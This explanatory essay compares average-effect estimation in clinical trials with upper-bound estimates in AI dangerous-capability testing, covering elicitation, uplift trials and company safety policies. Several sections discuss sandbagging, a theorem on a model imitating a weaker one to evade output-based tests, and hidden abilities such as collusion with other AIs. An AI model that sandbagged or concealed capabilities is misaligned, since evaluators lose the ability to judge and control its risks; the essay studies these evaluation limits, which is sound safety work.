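# Average effects in clinical trials and upper-bound estimates in AI capability testing

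## What clinical trials and dangerous-capability tests measure

A clinical trial is a study in which researchers give people a treatment and record what happens to them. Drug regulators use the results to decide which medicines companies may sell. A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as attacking a power grid's computers or making a biological weapon. AI developers and government institutes run these tests, often before a model's release, to decide what safeguards the model needs.

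The main result of a clinical trial is usually how much better patients do on average with a drug than without it. People who assess AI models for misuse want to know the most help a determined person could get from one. AI developers have run capability tests for only a few years, while medical researchers have been designing trials for decades. Evaluators can borrow trial methods only if those methods still work for estimating a maximum.

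### The average treatment effect

Suppose a patient takes a drug and lives another five years. To know what the drug did, a doctor would have to know how long the same patient would have lived without it. Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) for the same person's outcome without it, so the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Imbens and Rubin (2010), in *Causal Inference*, explain that these outcomes are called "potential" because only the one that matches the action taken ever occurs. Nobody can therefore observe both outcomes, or the difference between them, for the same person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

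One way round the problem is to assume that two units are alike, as a laboratory scientist might with two carefully prepared samples, and compare them directly. That is hard to believe of two patients. The statistical way gives up on the individual and looks for the average treatment effect, the mean difference between the outcomes a population would have with the treatment and without it:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

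Here E is the average over the population. The two averages on the right-hand side can come from different groups of people, as an invented population of four patients shows.

| Patient | Years lived with the drug, Y(1) | Years lived without it, Y(0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| B | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | +1 |

No researcher ever sees this whole table. Suppose a doctor correctly guesses that A and B will benefit most from the drug, gives it to them, and withholds it from C and D. The treated patients live 5.5 years on average and the untreated ones 3.5, so the drug appears to add two years, twice its true effect. The comparison is misleading because the doctor chose whom to treat based on how they would respond.

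Assigning treatment by lottery removes that dependence. There are six equally likely ways to pick two patients out of four. Three produce a difference of two years between the groups and three produce a difference of zero, so the average is one year, which is correct. Any single trial of four people would still give the wrong answer, but with thousands of patients the two groups are nearly alike and the difference is close to the true effect. In symbols, random assignment ensures that E[Y(1) | treated] = E[Y(1)] and E[Y(0) | untreated] = E[Y(0)]. Statisticians say that randomization identifies the average effect because researchers can observe the left side of each equation.

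Patient D would lose two years by taking the drug. Holland warns that if effects vary widely and we care about one particular unit, such as Patient D, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

### What each trial phase estimates

Drug developers run other tests before they measure a drug's average effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, describes four phases of trials in *Step 3*, its public guide to clinical research.

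Phase 1 lasts several months and involves 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers. Researchers adjust the dose to find out how much of the drug the body can tolerate and what its acute side effects are. At this stage they are looking for a limit, the maximum tolerated dose, which is the highest dose at which the rate of serious side effects stays at or below a chosen level.

In phase 2, up to several hundred patients with the disease take the drug for a few months to two years. Researchers look for early signs of efficacy and collect more data on side effects, but the FDA cautions that these studies are too small to show whether the drug will be beneficial. The University of North Carolina's *summary of the clinical trial phases* says phase 2 tests whether the drug "seems" to work in patients, and it omits "seems" when describing phase 3.

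Researchers usually estimate the average treatment effect in phase 3, which studies 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years to show whether the drug benefits a specific population. Phase 3 also supplies most of the safety data, since a larger and longer study is more likely to reveal harms that are rare or slow to appear. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2 and 25–30% of those pass phase 3, so 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 pass all three. Phase 4 follows several thousand patients after approval, alongside pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of reports of harm from medicines.

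### The steps of a dangerous-capability test

Capability tests also run in steps, but they take much less time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI developer Google DeepMind sets capability thresholds. The developer starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might want to cause harm and how a model could help them do it. It then derives a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase that person's ability to cause severe harm compared with existing tools. Google organizes its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) around levels of this kind, which can be hard to define. Shah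 and colleagues give the example of a model that can help an amateur build a bioweapon in a way that "meaningfully" increases the amateur's ability to do severe harm. Somebody has to decide what counts as "meaningfully" before anyone can write a test for it.

The next step is to choose a proxy task, a safe stand-in for the dangerous one. Evaluators cannot ask an amateur to build a bioweapon with a chatbot's help, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesize a pathogen. Other proxies include tasks that the model carries out by itself with software tools, and written answers that an expert marks. If the proxy poorly matches the real task, the rest of the test is of little use. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that results on the proxy should first predict results on similar tasks, for example by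 explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data. That threshold is fairly low, since a proxy could meet it and still leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

Evaluators then try to get the best performance they can out of the model, the step with no clear counterpart in a phase 3 trial, and record a score. The score describes the model's potential to cause harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, points out that actual harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting in which the model runs and any filters on its output.

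Finally, the developer compares the score with a figure that represents the threshold, or with a lower one that leaves time to prepare. If the score is below that figure, the developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm and needs no special safeguards. Otherwise, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users or restricting access. Under the European Commission's chapter, a company that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards and then repeat the assessment.

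### Elicitation, ceilings and uplift

Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticize one another. Evaluators may also allow the model more computing time or fine-tune it (train it further on relevant examples). The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

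A model's capability ceiling is the best performance it can reach on a task under a stated set of elicitation methods and a stated budget. Without both, the term has no definite meaning because, as Shah and colleagues concede, there will always be some further way to improve the score. They consider putting in more effort than any attacker would, but judge this probably too cautious and a poor use of resources. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, take the stricter view that evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, or else a failure to find one means little. The European Commission's chapter says companies should match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the threat scenario.

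AI companies' testing methods may not match those of real threat actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, gave Google DeepMind 50% on this point. The company had written that it would "seek to equip the model" with suitable tools, which the reviewers took as a statement of intent. They found no justification that its methods matched those of real threat actors.

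Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, also makes elicitation harder. A model might recognize that evaluators are testing its hacking ability and do badly on purpose, whereas a drug cannot detect that it is in a trial. Barnett and Thiergart think fine-tuning might overcome sandbagging where people can supply examples of good performance for the model to learn from. This would not work for an attack that no human has thought of yet, because no one could supply the examples.

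Uplift is how much access to an AI model improves a person's performance over what they could do with other resources. In the notation used for trials, if Y(1) is a person's score with the model and Y(0) is the same person's score with search engines and textbooks, average uplift is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). This is an average treatment effect, which a randomized trial can estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it, partly because it allows comparison between tasks that are scored differently. The ratio doesn't show the absolute gain. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 18% to 90% both give a ratio of 5, though the gains are 4 and 72 percentage points. When people score zero without the model and more than zero with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny.

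### Ten methods and one task

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model on a single proxy task, breaking into a practice computer system. Evaluators try ten elicitation methods, making 100 attempts with each. The developer has decided in advance that a success rate of 10% or more calls for extra safeguards.

| Elicitation method | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 |
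| Request with worked examples | 0 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 1 |
| Task split into parts | 1 |
| More computing time | 2 |
| Internet access | 0 |
| Access to a programming tool | 2 |
| Several copies in debate | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on related tasks | 2 |
| Purpose-built software that lets the model test and revise its attack | 40 |

The mean is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 40) / 10 = 4.9%, which is under the 10% line, so a developer using the mean can release the model as it is. If the developer uses the maximum, 40%, it has to add safeguards first.

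The mean is the chance that someone who picks one of the ten methods at random will succeed on a given attempt. But an attacker who knows about the last method has no reason to use the other nine. The mean also depends on which methods the evaluators included. If they had tried another ninety that never worked, it would have dropped to 0.49% with no change in the model.

The maximum can also mislead, because it reflects only the methods someone has tried. If nobody had thought of the last method, the highest score would have been 2%, and both figures would have supported release. Barnett and Thiergart describe a similar case. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one type in a security benchmark. A later project, Naptime, put new software around the same model, which then exploited 71% with a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. Whether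 a test can ever supply an "upper bound" depends on which of the phrase's several meanings is intended.

### Which figure suits which decision

The average effect is a sensible starting point for a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug, because the decision covers a whole population. Patients cannot choose to respond like patient A, and nobody knows beforehand who will respond like patient D. Multiplying the average effect by the number of patients gives the total gain, which is four years in the first table after subtracting D's loss.

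Attackers can drop a method that fails and reuse or share one that works, so the nine poor methods in the second table do not offset the tenth. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly distinguish worst-case uplift for determined bad actors from average improvements for typical users.

Clinical trials and capability tests differ in emphasis, because clinical research also looks beyond average effects. Phase 1 researchers look for a dose limit, and a regulator can refuse a drug with a good average effect because of a few severe reactions. Trials also commonly report results for subgroups. Holland recommends estimating the effect separately in parts of the population, since different estimates show that the effect is not the same for everyone. In the four-patient table, A and B gain an average of three years, while C and D lose an average of one.

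Capability testers use averages too. The 40% in the second table is an average over 100 attempts with one method, and the assessor looks for a maximum only across methods. Testers also have to consider people other than attackers, because the European Commission's chapter asks companies to test a model with the tools it is expected to have in ordinary use, as well as with a misuse actor's methods.

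## Three meanings of "upper bound" and whether tests can supply one

An evaluator who reports that an AI model can break into a practice computer system "at most" some percentage of the time could mean any of three things.

An upper confidence limit applies to one fixed procedure. The evaluator makes the same request with the same tools many times, counts the successes, and computes a value that falls below the true success rate in at most, say, 5% of repeated studies.

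A capability ceiling is the highest success rate across a set of procedures, within a stated budget.

An attacker cap is a limit on what the people in a threat scenario will achieve with the model. To estimate one, a developer finds stand-ins who are at least as able as those people, asks them to try to misuse the model, and takes their best result.

### One model, three figures

In the example with ten elicitation methods, the model succeeded in none of 100 attempts when evaluators made a plain request, and in 40 of 100 when they gave it purpose-built software. Suppose they repeat the plain request until they have 3,000 failures and no successes. The usual formula for zero events gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 0.1%. Suppose also that the threat scenario involves only amateurs, who could not write the software themselves. The developer's stand-ins for these amateurs, working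 without the software, succeed in 2 of 100 attempts with their best method.

| Quantity | Methods it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence limit | Plain request only | 0.1% |
| Attacker cap | Whatever amateurs could use | about 2% |
| Capability ceiling | All ten methods | about 40% |

Another 27,000 failed plain requests would cut the confidence limit to 0.01% and leave the other two figures unchanged. If somebody posted the purpose-built software online, the amateurs could use it too, and the attacker cap would rise from 2% to 40% with no change in the model. The 2% is only an estimate. Two successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so a careful evaluator would also put a confidence limit on the attacker cap.

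Let p(m) be the model's success rate with method m. A confidence limit bounds p(m) for one method. The capability ceiling is the largest p(m) over M, the set of methods the evaluators allow. For misuse, the largest p(m) over A, the set of methods available to attackers, is what matters. The ceiling over M is a safe cap on attackers' success rate if, for every method in A, M contains that method or one that works at least as well.

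Confidence limits can be very useful in drug trials because a regulator approves a drug at particular doses for a particular use. An AI developer cannot limit attackers to particular methods in the same way.

### The argument that tests give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish what a model is able to do but cannot establish what it is unable to do. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

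1. If a model completes a task in a test, it can do at least that much.
2. If a model fails, evaluators learn only that it failed with the methods they used.
3. Other methods can turn failure into success. These include further training, new software around the model and new ways of interacting with it.
4. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have got the best out of a model.
5. Therefore a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, and tests cannot set an upper bound.

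The main evidence for the third premise is that putting new software around a model can sharply improve its performance, as Naptime did with GPT-4 Turbo. Barnett and Thiergart add that models can learn from material in their prompts. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may therefore look safe, yet learn the missing skills while somebody is using it.

Even the first premise supports only a narrow conclusion. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attacks do not come from a standard set. The third premise rests on examples, which show that large jumps happen but not how often. The fourth sets a stricter standard than an upper bound requires, because an evaluator can judge that nobody in a particular group is likely to find a much better method without knowing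 that the current one is the best possible.

The conclusion applies to capability ceilings over all possible methods. It does not affect a confidence limit, which does not cover other methods, and it affects an attacker cap only if attackers might find something that the stand-ins missed.

### How far the lower bound falls short

A lower bound is more useful if evaluators know how far the true value might be above it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this gap mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale and assume that tests detect each level at some rate and never give false alarms. Their estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

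If the detection rate is a constant k, the chance that the tests miss everything in the top g units of a model's ability is e^(−kg). The estimate then falls short by about 1/k on average. With k = 2 the shortfall is half a unit, and with k = 0.5 it is two units. (Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but by their own formula, the expected estimate minus the true level, it is negative.)

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the developer has set a danger threshold at 5, and a model has reached 10. With k = 0.5, the chance that no test reveals the crossing is e^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If evaluators lack the resources to write hard tests and the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of a miss rises to e^(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or about 41%. With k = 2 below level 6 and 0.1 above it, the chance is only about 9%, because the sensitive tests between levels 5 and 6 are likely to reveal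 the crossing. If the developer instead sets the threshold in the thinly tested region, Bova and colleagues find that the chance of a miss can exceed 80%.

An evaluator who knew k could turn the lower bound into an upper confidence limit. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, the true level would lie more than 3/k above the estimate no more than about 5% of the time. The evaluator would add 1.5 units to the estimate if k were 2, but 6 units if k were 0.5, which would make the limit nearly useless on a ten-point scale. But Bova and colleagues concede that the distribution of the estimate will usually be hard to work out accurately, and measuring k would require models whose true level is already known. The method also fails if a model deliberately hides its ability, because the detection rate is zero above the level it shows, which makes 3/k infinite.

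### A model that imitates a weaker one

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, no test of a model's outputs could reveal this kind of hiding. The proof compares agents by which inputs they can tell apart. A model is at least as discerning as its evaluator if it can distinguish every pair of inputs that the evaluator can. Such a model can work out what the evaluator perceives by ignoring its own extra distinctions. So if P_A(s) is what the evaluator perceives in an input s, and P_B(s) is what the model perceives, there is a function h for which P_A(s) = h(P_B(s)).

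Suppose a weaker agent's answers depend only on what the evaluator perceives, so that its answer to s is E(P_A(s)) for some rule E. The model can answer E(h(P_B(s))), which matches the weaker agent's answer on every input, so it will pass and fail exactly the same tests. A companion result shows that if the model can distinguish everything that another agent can, it can copy that agent exactly, and then even a far more discerning evaluator who sees only outputs cannot tell the two apart.

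The reverse trick is impossible because a model that cannot distinguish two inputs has to give both the same answer. If no answer is correct for both, it gets at least one wrong.

Mahran illustrates this with twenty worked solutions, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The evaluator reads only final answers. It sends the model a solution and accepts any reply with the same final answer.

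- A model that understands the reasoning but hides this can always reply with a valid solution that has the right final answer. It passes every time.
- A model that cannot read the reasoning at all can give exactly the same replies, and it passes too.
- A model that misreads 8 as 3 fails at least once, although it is hiding nothing.

An evaluator who treated failure as a sign of concealment would accuse the honest third model and clear the first. Adding a second evaluator who reads the reasoning lets a cooperative model prove that it can read the reasoning too. But a model that keeps hiding the ability now fails on every flawed solution, just like the model that lacks it, so the evaluators still cannot tell the two apart, even with harder tests.

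The theorem assumes that the model's reply depends only on the current input, with no memory of earlier questions. (If the model picks its words partly at random, Mahran counts the random seed as part of the input.) It also assumes that the model distinguishes any two inputs either fully or not at all, whereas real models often distinguish them only partly. Finally, the theorem shows only that a perfect imitation exists. It does not show that the model could compute it, has enough information about the weaker agent to copy it, or would be disposed to do so.

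The discernment condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Mahran counts copying as a way of telling inputs apart, so a model that can repeat its prompt word for word can tell all prompts apart, even if it doesn't understand them. Most chatbots would probably qualify for ordinary prompts. If such a model doesn't hide its abilities, it must be because it imitates poorly or has no motive to hide them, and the theorem doesn't cover either possibility.

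The result also applies only to a fixed model. Fine-tuning the model, or adding random noise to its weights (the numbers it learned in training), creates a different model that may no longer hide its abilities. Both techniques have exposed deliberately hidden abilities in experiments. The theorem doesn't cover imperfect imitation either. Evaluators can also check the model's answers against a source it doesn't control, such as a log it cannot write to. Looking inside the model may not settle the question, because a probe can give the same reading for two internal states that the model processes differently.

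Mahran concludes that a model's outputs alone can show that it lacks an ability only on the assumption that the model is cooperating. A developer would need other evidence to support that assumption.

### Bounds against a named attacker

The nonprofit Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound, which Barnett and Thiergart say evaluations cannot do. But the bound in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is narrower, because it covers only particular models in a particular deployment. When evaluating misuse, the developer uses a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as the people it is worried about.

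Redwood gives the example of a developer that employs 100 full-time contractors to attack its model. The contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try the same thing, and each is probably more skilled. Evaluators can also have advantages that outsiders lack. Barnett and Thiergart mention access to versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights.

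Barnett and Thiergart accept this reply in principle. They write that their argument against upper bounds is weaker for misuse, because evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit from the model. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a government's specialists, whose abilities are classified. But in 2024 they judged it extremely likely that evaluations were overlooking important threats or failing to bring out what models could do. The remaining disagreement is about how good evaluators are compared with particular attackers, and evidence could help settle it.

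Head counts can mislead here because attackers have no deadline. If 100 contractors work for the EU code's suggested minimum of 20 business days, they put in 2,000 working days, while ten attackers working for a year put in about 2,500.

Even stand-ins who are as good as each individual attacker can fall short of the attackers as a group. Suppose one evaluation team and ten attacking teams are equally able and work independently. Each team has a 1 in 11 chance of finding the best method, so there is a 10 in 11 chance that at least one attacking team beats the evaluators. Redwood avoids this problem by comparing the contractors with the combined pool of terrorists.

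Google DeepMind's researchers recommend putting in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. By the same arithmetic, a developer that only matches a typical attacker should expect someone in a large group of attackers to do better. The researchers acknowledge that the right amount of effort is still an open question.

Developers can sometimes check how skilled their stand-ins are. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), once AI can automate or greatly speed up research, the company plans to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) than the combined participants in its established bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report flaws. This goal concerns safeguards rather than raw capability, but the company could measure the two groups' relative skill by comparing their results instead of guessing.

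An attacker cap can also go out of date, as it did when the purpose-built software went online. Redwood Research therefore limits its claim to "stationary" deployments, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. When methods improve, the developer runs the tests again. Stand-ins can read newly published methods too, so they can keep up with a lone attacker who relies on public research. This works if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result. Once anyone can download the weights, the stand-ins would have to match whatever the world's researchers might later do with the model, and Redwood doubts a developer could arrange that.

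### Bounding what the model might do by itself

Redwood calls the work described so far human-bounding elicitation. It puts an upper bound on what people could get out of a model by prompting, fine-tuning or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do if something in real use triggers dangerous behavior that the test did not. The stand-in here is another model that the developer prepares to behave at least as badly as the real one might.

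Skilled contractors can set an upper bound on how much amateurs could misuse a model, yet still miss an ability that the model withholds until after release. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that autonomous systems might use capabilities that no human evaluator found.

Redwood describes two ways to prepare the stand-in. One is to prompt a version of the model trained to help with every request, including harmful ones, to do the dangerous task. This should remove a general reluctance to cause harm, since training would expose and correct it. It may not remove sandbagging that occurs only on a few important tests. The developer would then have to argue that such sandbagging is unlikely, perhaps because the model cannot produce sandbagging strategies when asked, or because its scores follow the trend set by earlier models. The first argument weakens as models become better at strategic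 reasoning.

The other way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Mahran's theorem doesn't cover this method, because fine-tuning changes the model, but the method can still fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and picks five at random for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and training has not directly corrected the sandbagging. Redwood's example is collusion with other AI systems, an ability a model would have particular reason to hide.

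Training on human examples can also hold a model back, because the best strategy for a model may not be the one a person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent trained to copy those participants might do worse than one left to work its own way. Redwood regards how well elicitation works as a messy empirical question. Since elicitation could fail for such ordinary reasons, a developer needs evidence that it worked on the model being tested.

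### What company policies and the EU code require

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found provisions on elicitation in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. The wording differs a good deal between companies, and some of it has changed since the survey.

In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026 and still the latest listed on its *Frontier Safety* page that July, Google DeepMind writes that it will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in order to assess the systems that others will probably build with the model. Scaffolding is software around the model, and inference compute is the computing power the model uses while answering. Google concedes that other actors "may put significantly more effort" into elicitation than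 it puts into assessing risk. Its evaluators are not an adequate stand-in for those actors, and Google says its evaluations must be conservative to compensate. It makes an exception for AI research itself, where it does not expect other groups to try much harder than it does.

Anthropic's testing rules have moved from numbers to general aims. Earlier versions included specifics such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024 the company replaced some of these with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, saying that specific methods could become outdated and that the science was too immature to set an exact buffer size. The version in force since July 2026 has no explicit standard for elicitation, though Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk and sharing its findings.

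OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the most ambitious goal of the three, to measure "the full extent of model capabilities". But AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as regarding any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it can either use an elicitation method that overcomes it or adopt a "conservative upper bound" based on results without sandbagging. This bound could mean a confidence limit on those results or a guess at what the model could do with better methods, and the example at the start shows how much the two can differ. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the April 2025 framework.

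The EU code asks companies to match the elicitation abilities of misuse actors. This is closer to an attacker cap, but it leaves each company to judge how capable those actors are.

This wording can have legal consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. A company would find it easier to show that it had made a significant effort than that it had outperformed a named attacker. The same review scored twelve companies' frameworks, with a median of 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. A company that adopted the best competitor's practice on every criterion would have scored only 39%.

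### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Taken literally, the argument for lower bounds implies that nobody can rule out any capability in any model. A developer that added its strongest safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out a capability would have to add them to every model. In practice, companies have to decide how much doubt to tolerate and who has to prove what.

Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the critical levels poses an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. This treats a null result as evidence of inability. The main protection is an alert threshold, set so that Google gets a warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response,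 usually safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold instead.

Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or if stronger safeguards were in place, so a model with an unclear result would need the safeguards. The current policy instead relies on periodic risk reports, in which the company sets out its evidence, says whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and explains why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

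*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says that one reason for the change was that the old policy created perverse incentives around capability thresholds. A company has a reason to read an unclear result as clearly below the threshold if that result would trigger expensive safeguards, and a reason not to test thoroughly if it would trigger nothing.

OpenAI faced such a decision in 2026. Under its framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them even during development. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company began strengthening its security and monitoring while it was still unsure whether Astra met the threshold.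 Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. The extra evaluations could settle the question because they found the capability. If they had found nothing, OpenAI would still have had to decide whether its evaluators had tried hard enough.

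## Average uplift and the users it can hide

The result of an uplift trial depends on the participants as well as the model. If researchers randomly choose which participants can use the model and which have only ordinary resources, comparing the two groups gives an unbiased estimate of average uplift. But few people who sign up for such a trial resemble a determined attacker, and a large gain for those few might barely change the average.

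### Novices in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's effect on biology, ran what was then the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using chatbots, and the staff who judged the work did not know which group it came from.

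The main outcome was finishing three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. Two more finishers would have given the AI group the higher rate. The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

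Most of the other results favoured the AI group, which did better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but a person's group might have affected their attendance.

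After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. The estimated risk ratio for the three core tasks was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) of 0.69 to 2.35. For a hypothetical further task of the same kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both intervals include 1, the value that would mean no effect. The 1.42 applies to one typical task, and the measured effect on finishing the whole sequence is still 0.79.

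The trial was inconclusive mainly because so few people finished. Its designers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The group's forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the rate seen in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

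*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center. Researchers randomly assigned ten employees to work with or without AI, five in each group. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished a three-day task, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favor about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which could hide a difference between the groups.

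Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, since a task that most of the control group can finish leaves little room for uplift to show. Active Site's core tasks were hard enough for the internet group, but they were about as hard for the AI group, and only nine people finished them in total, too few to compare the groups. An ideal task would be nearly impossible without AI and feasible with it, but researchers run the trial to find out whether such a task exists for a given model.

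### Trials at a computer

Uplift looks much larger when participants don't have to handle equipment. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and design problems from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio ran the study jointly. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

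The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI and no AI by a fixed rule. They chose their tasks from a sheet that showed the starting condition, so they could in principle have matched easy tasks to one condition. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each in a randomly assigned condition. However many answers ten people give, another ten might use AI quite differently. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold gain on one benchmark as the most extreme case, which is hard to reconcile with an overall figure of 4.16 if that figure is a simple ratio of accuracies.

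The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift trial test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. If the model does better alone than people do with it, they aren't getting all they could from it, and average uplift understates what a better user might achieve.

Anthropic has run similar trials with more skilled people. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked 18 points where an error would make the whole procedure fail. Twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 such errors on average, against 6.6 for ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's plans were also significantly better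 than those of six biologists who had only the internet. Five plans the model wrote as an autonomous agent averaged 4.0 errors. The card does not say that Anthropic assigned people to groups at random, so differences between the biologists may account for part of the gap.

Anthropic judged this trial by the mean. It would have called the result notable if the biologists using the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors. Suppose one of the twelve had written a flawless plan while the other eleven made five errors each. The mean would have been 55/12, or about 4.6, so the result would not have been notable. In a companion trial, ten biologists planned a catastrophic scenario, and a single plan that graders judged both credible and substantially improved by the model would have been enough. No plan met that standard. Anthropic used a mean in the virology trial because the procedure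 is already published. But a published procedure can still be too difficult for most people, so it would be worth knowing when someone first gets it right with a model's help.

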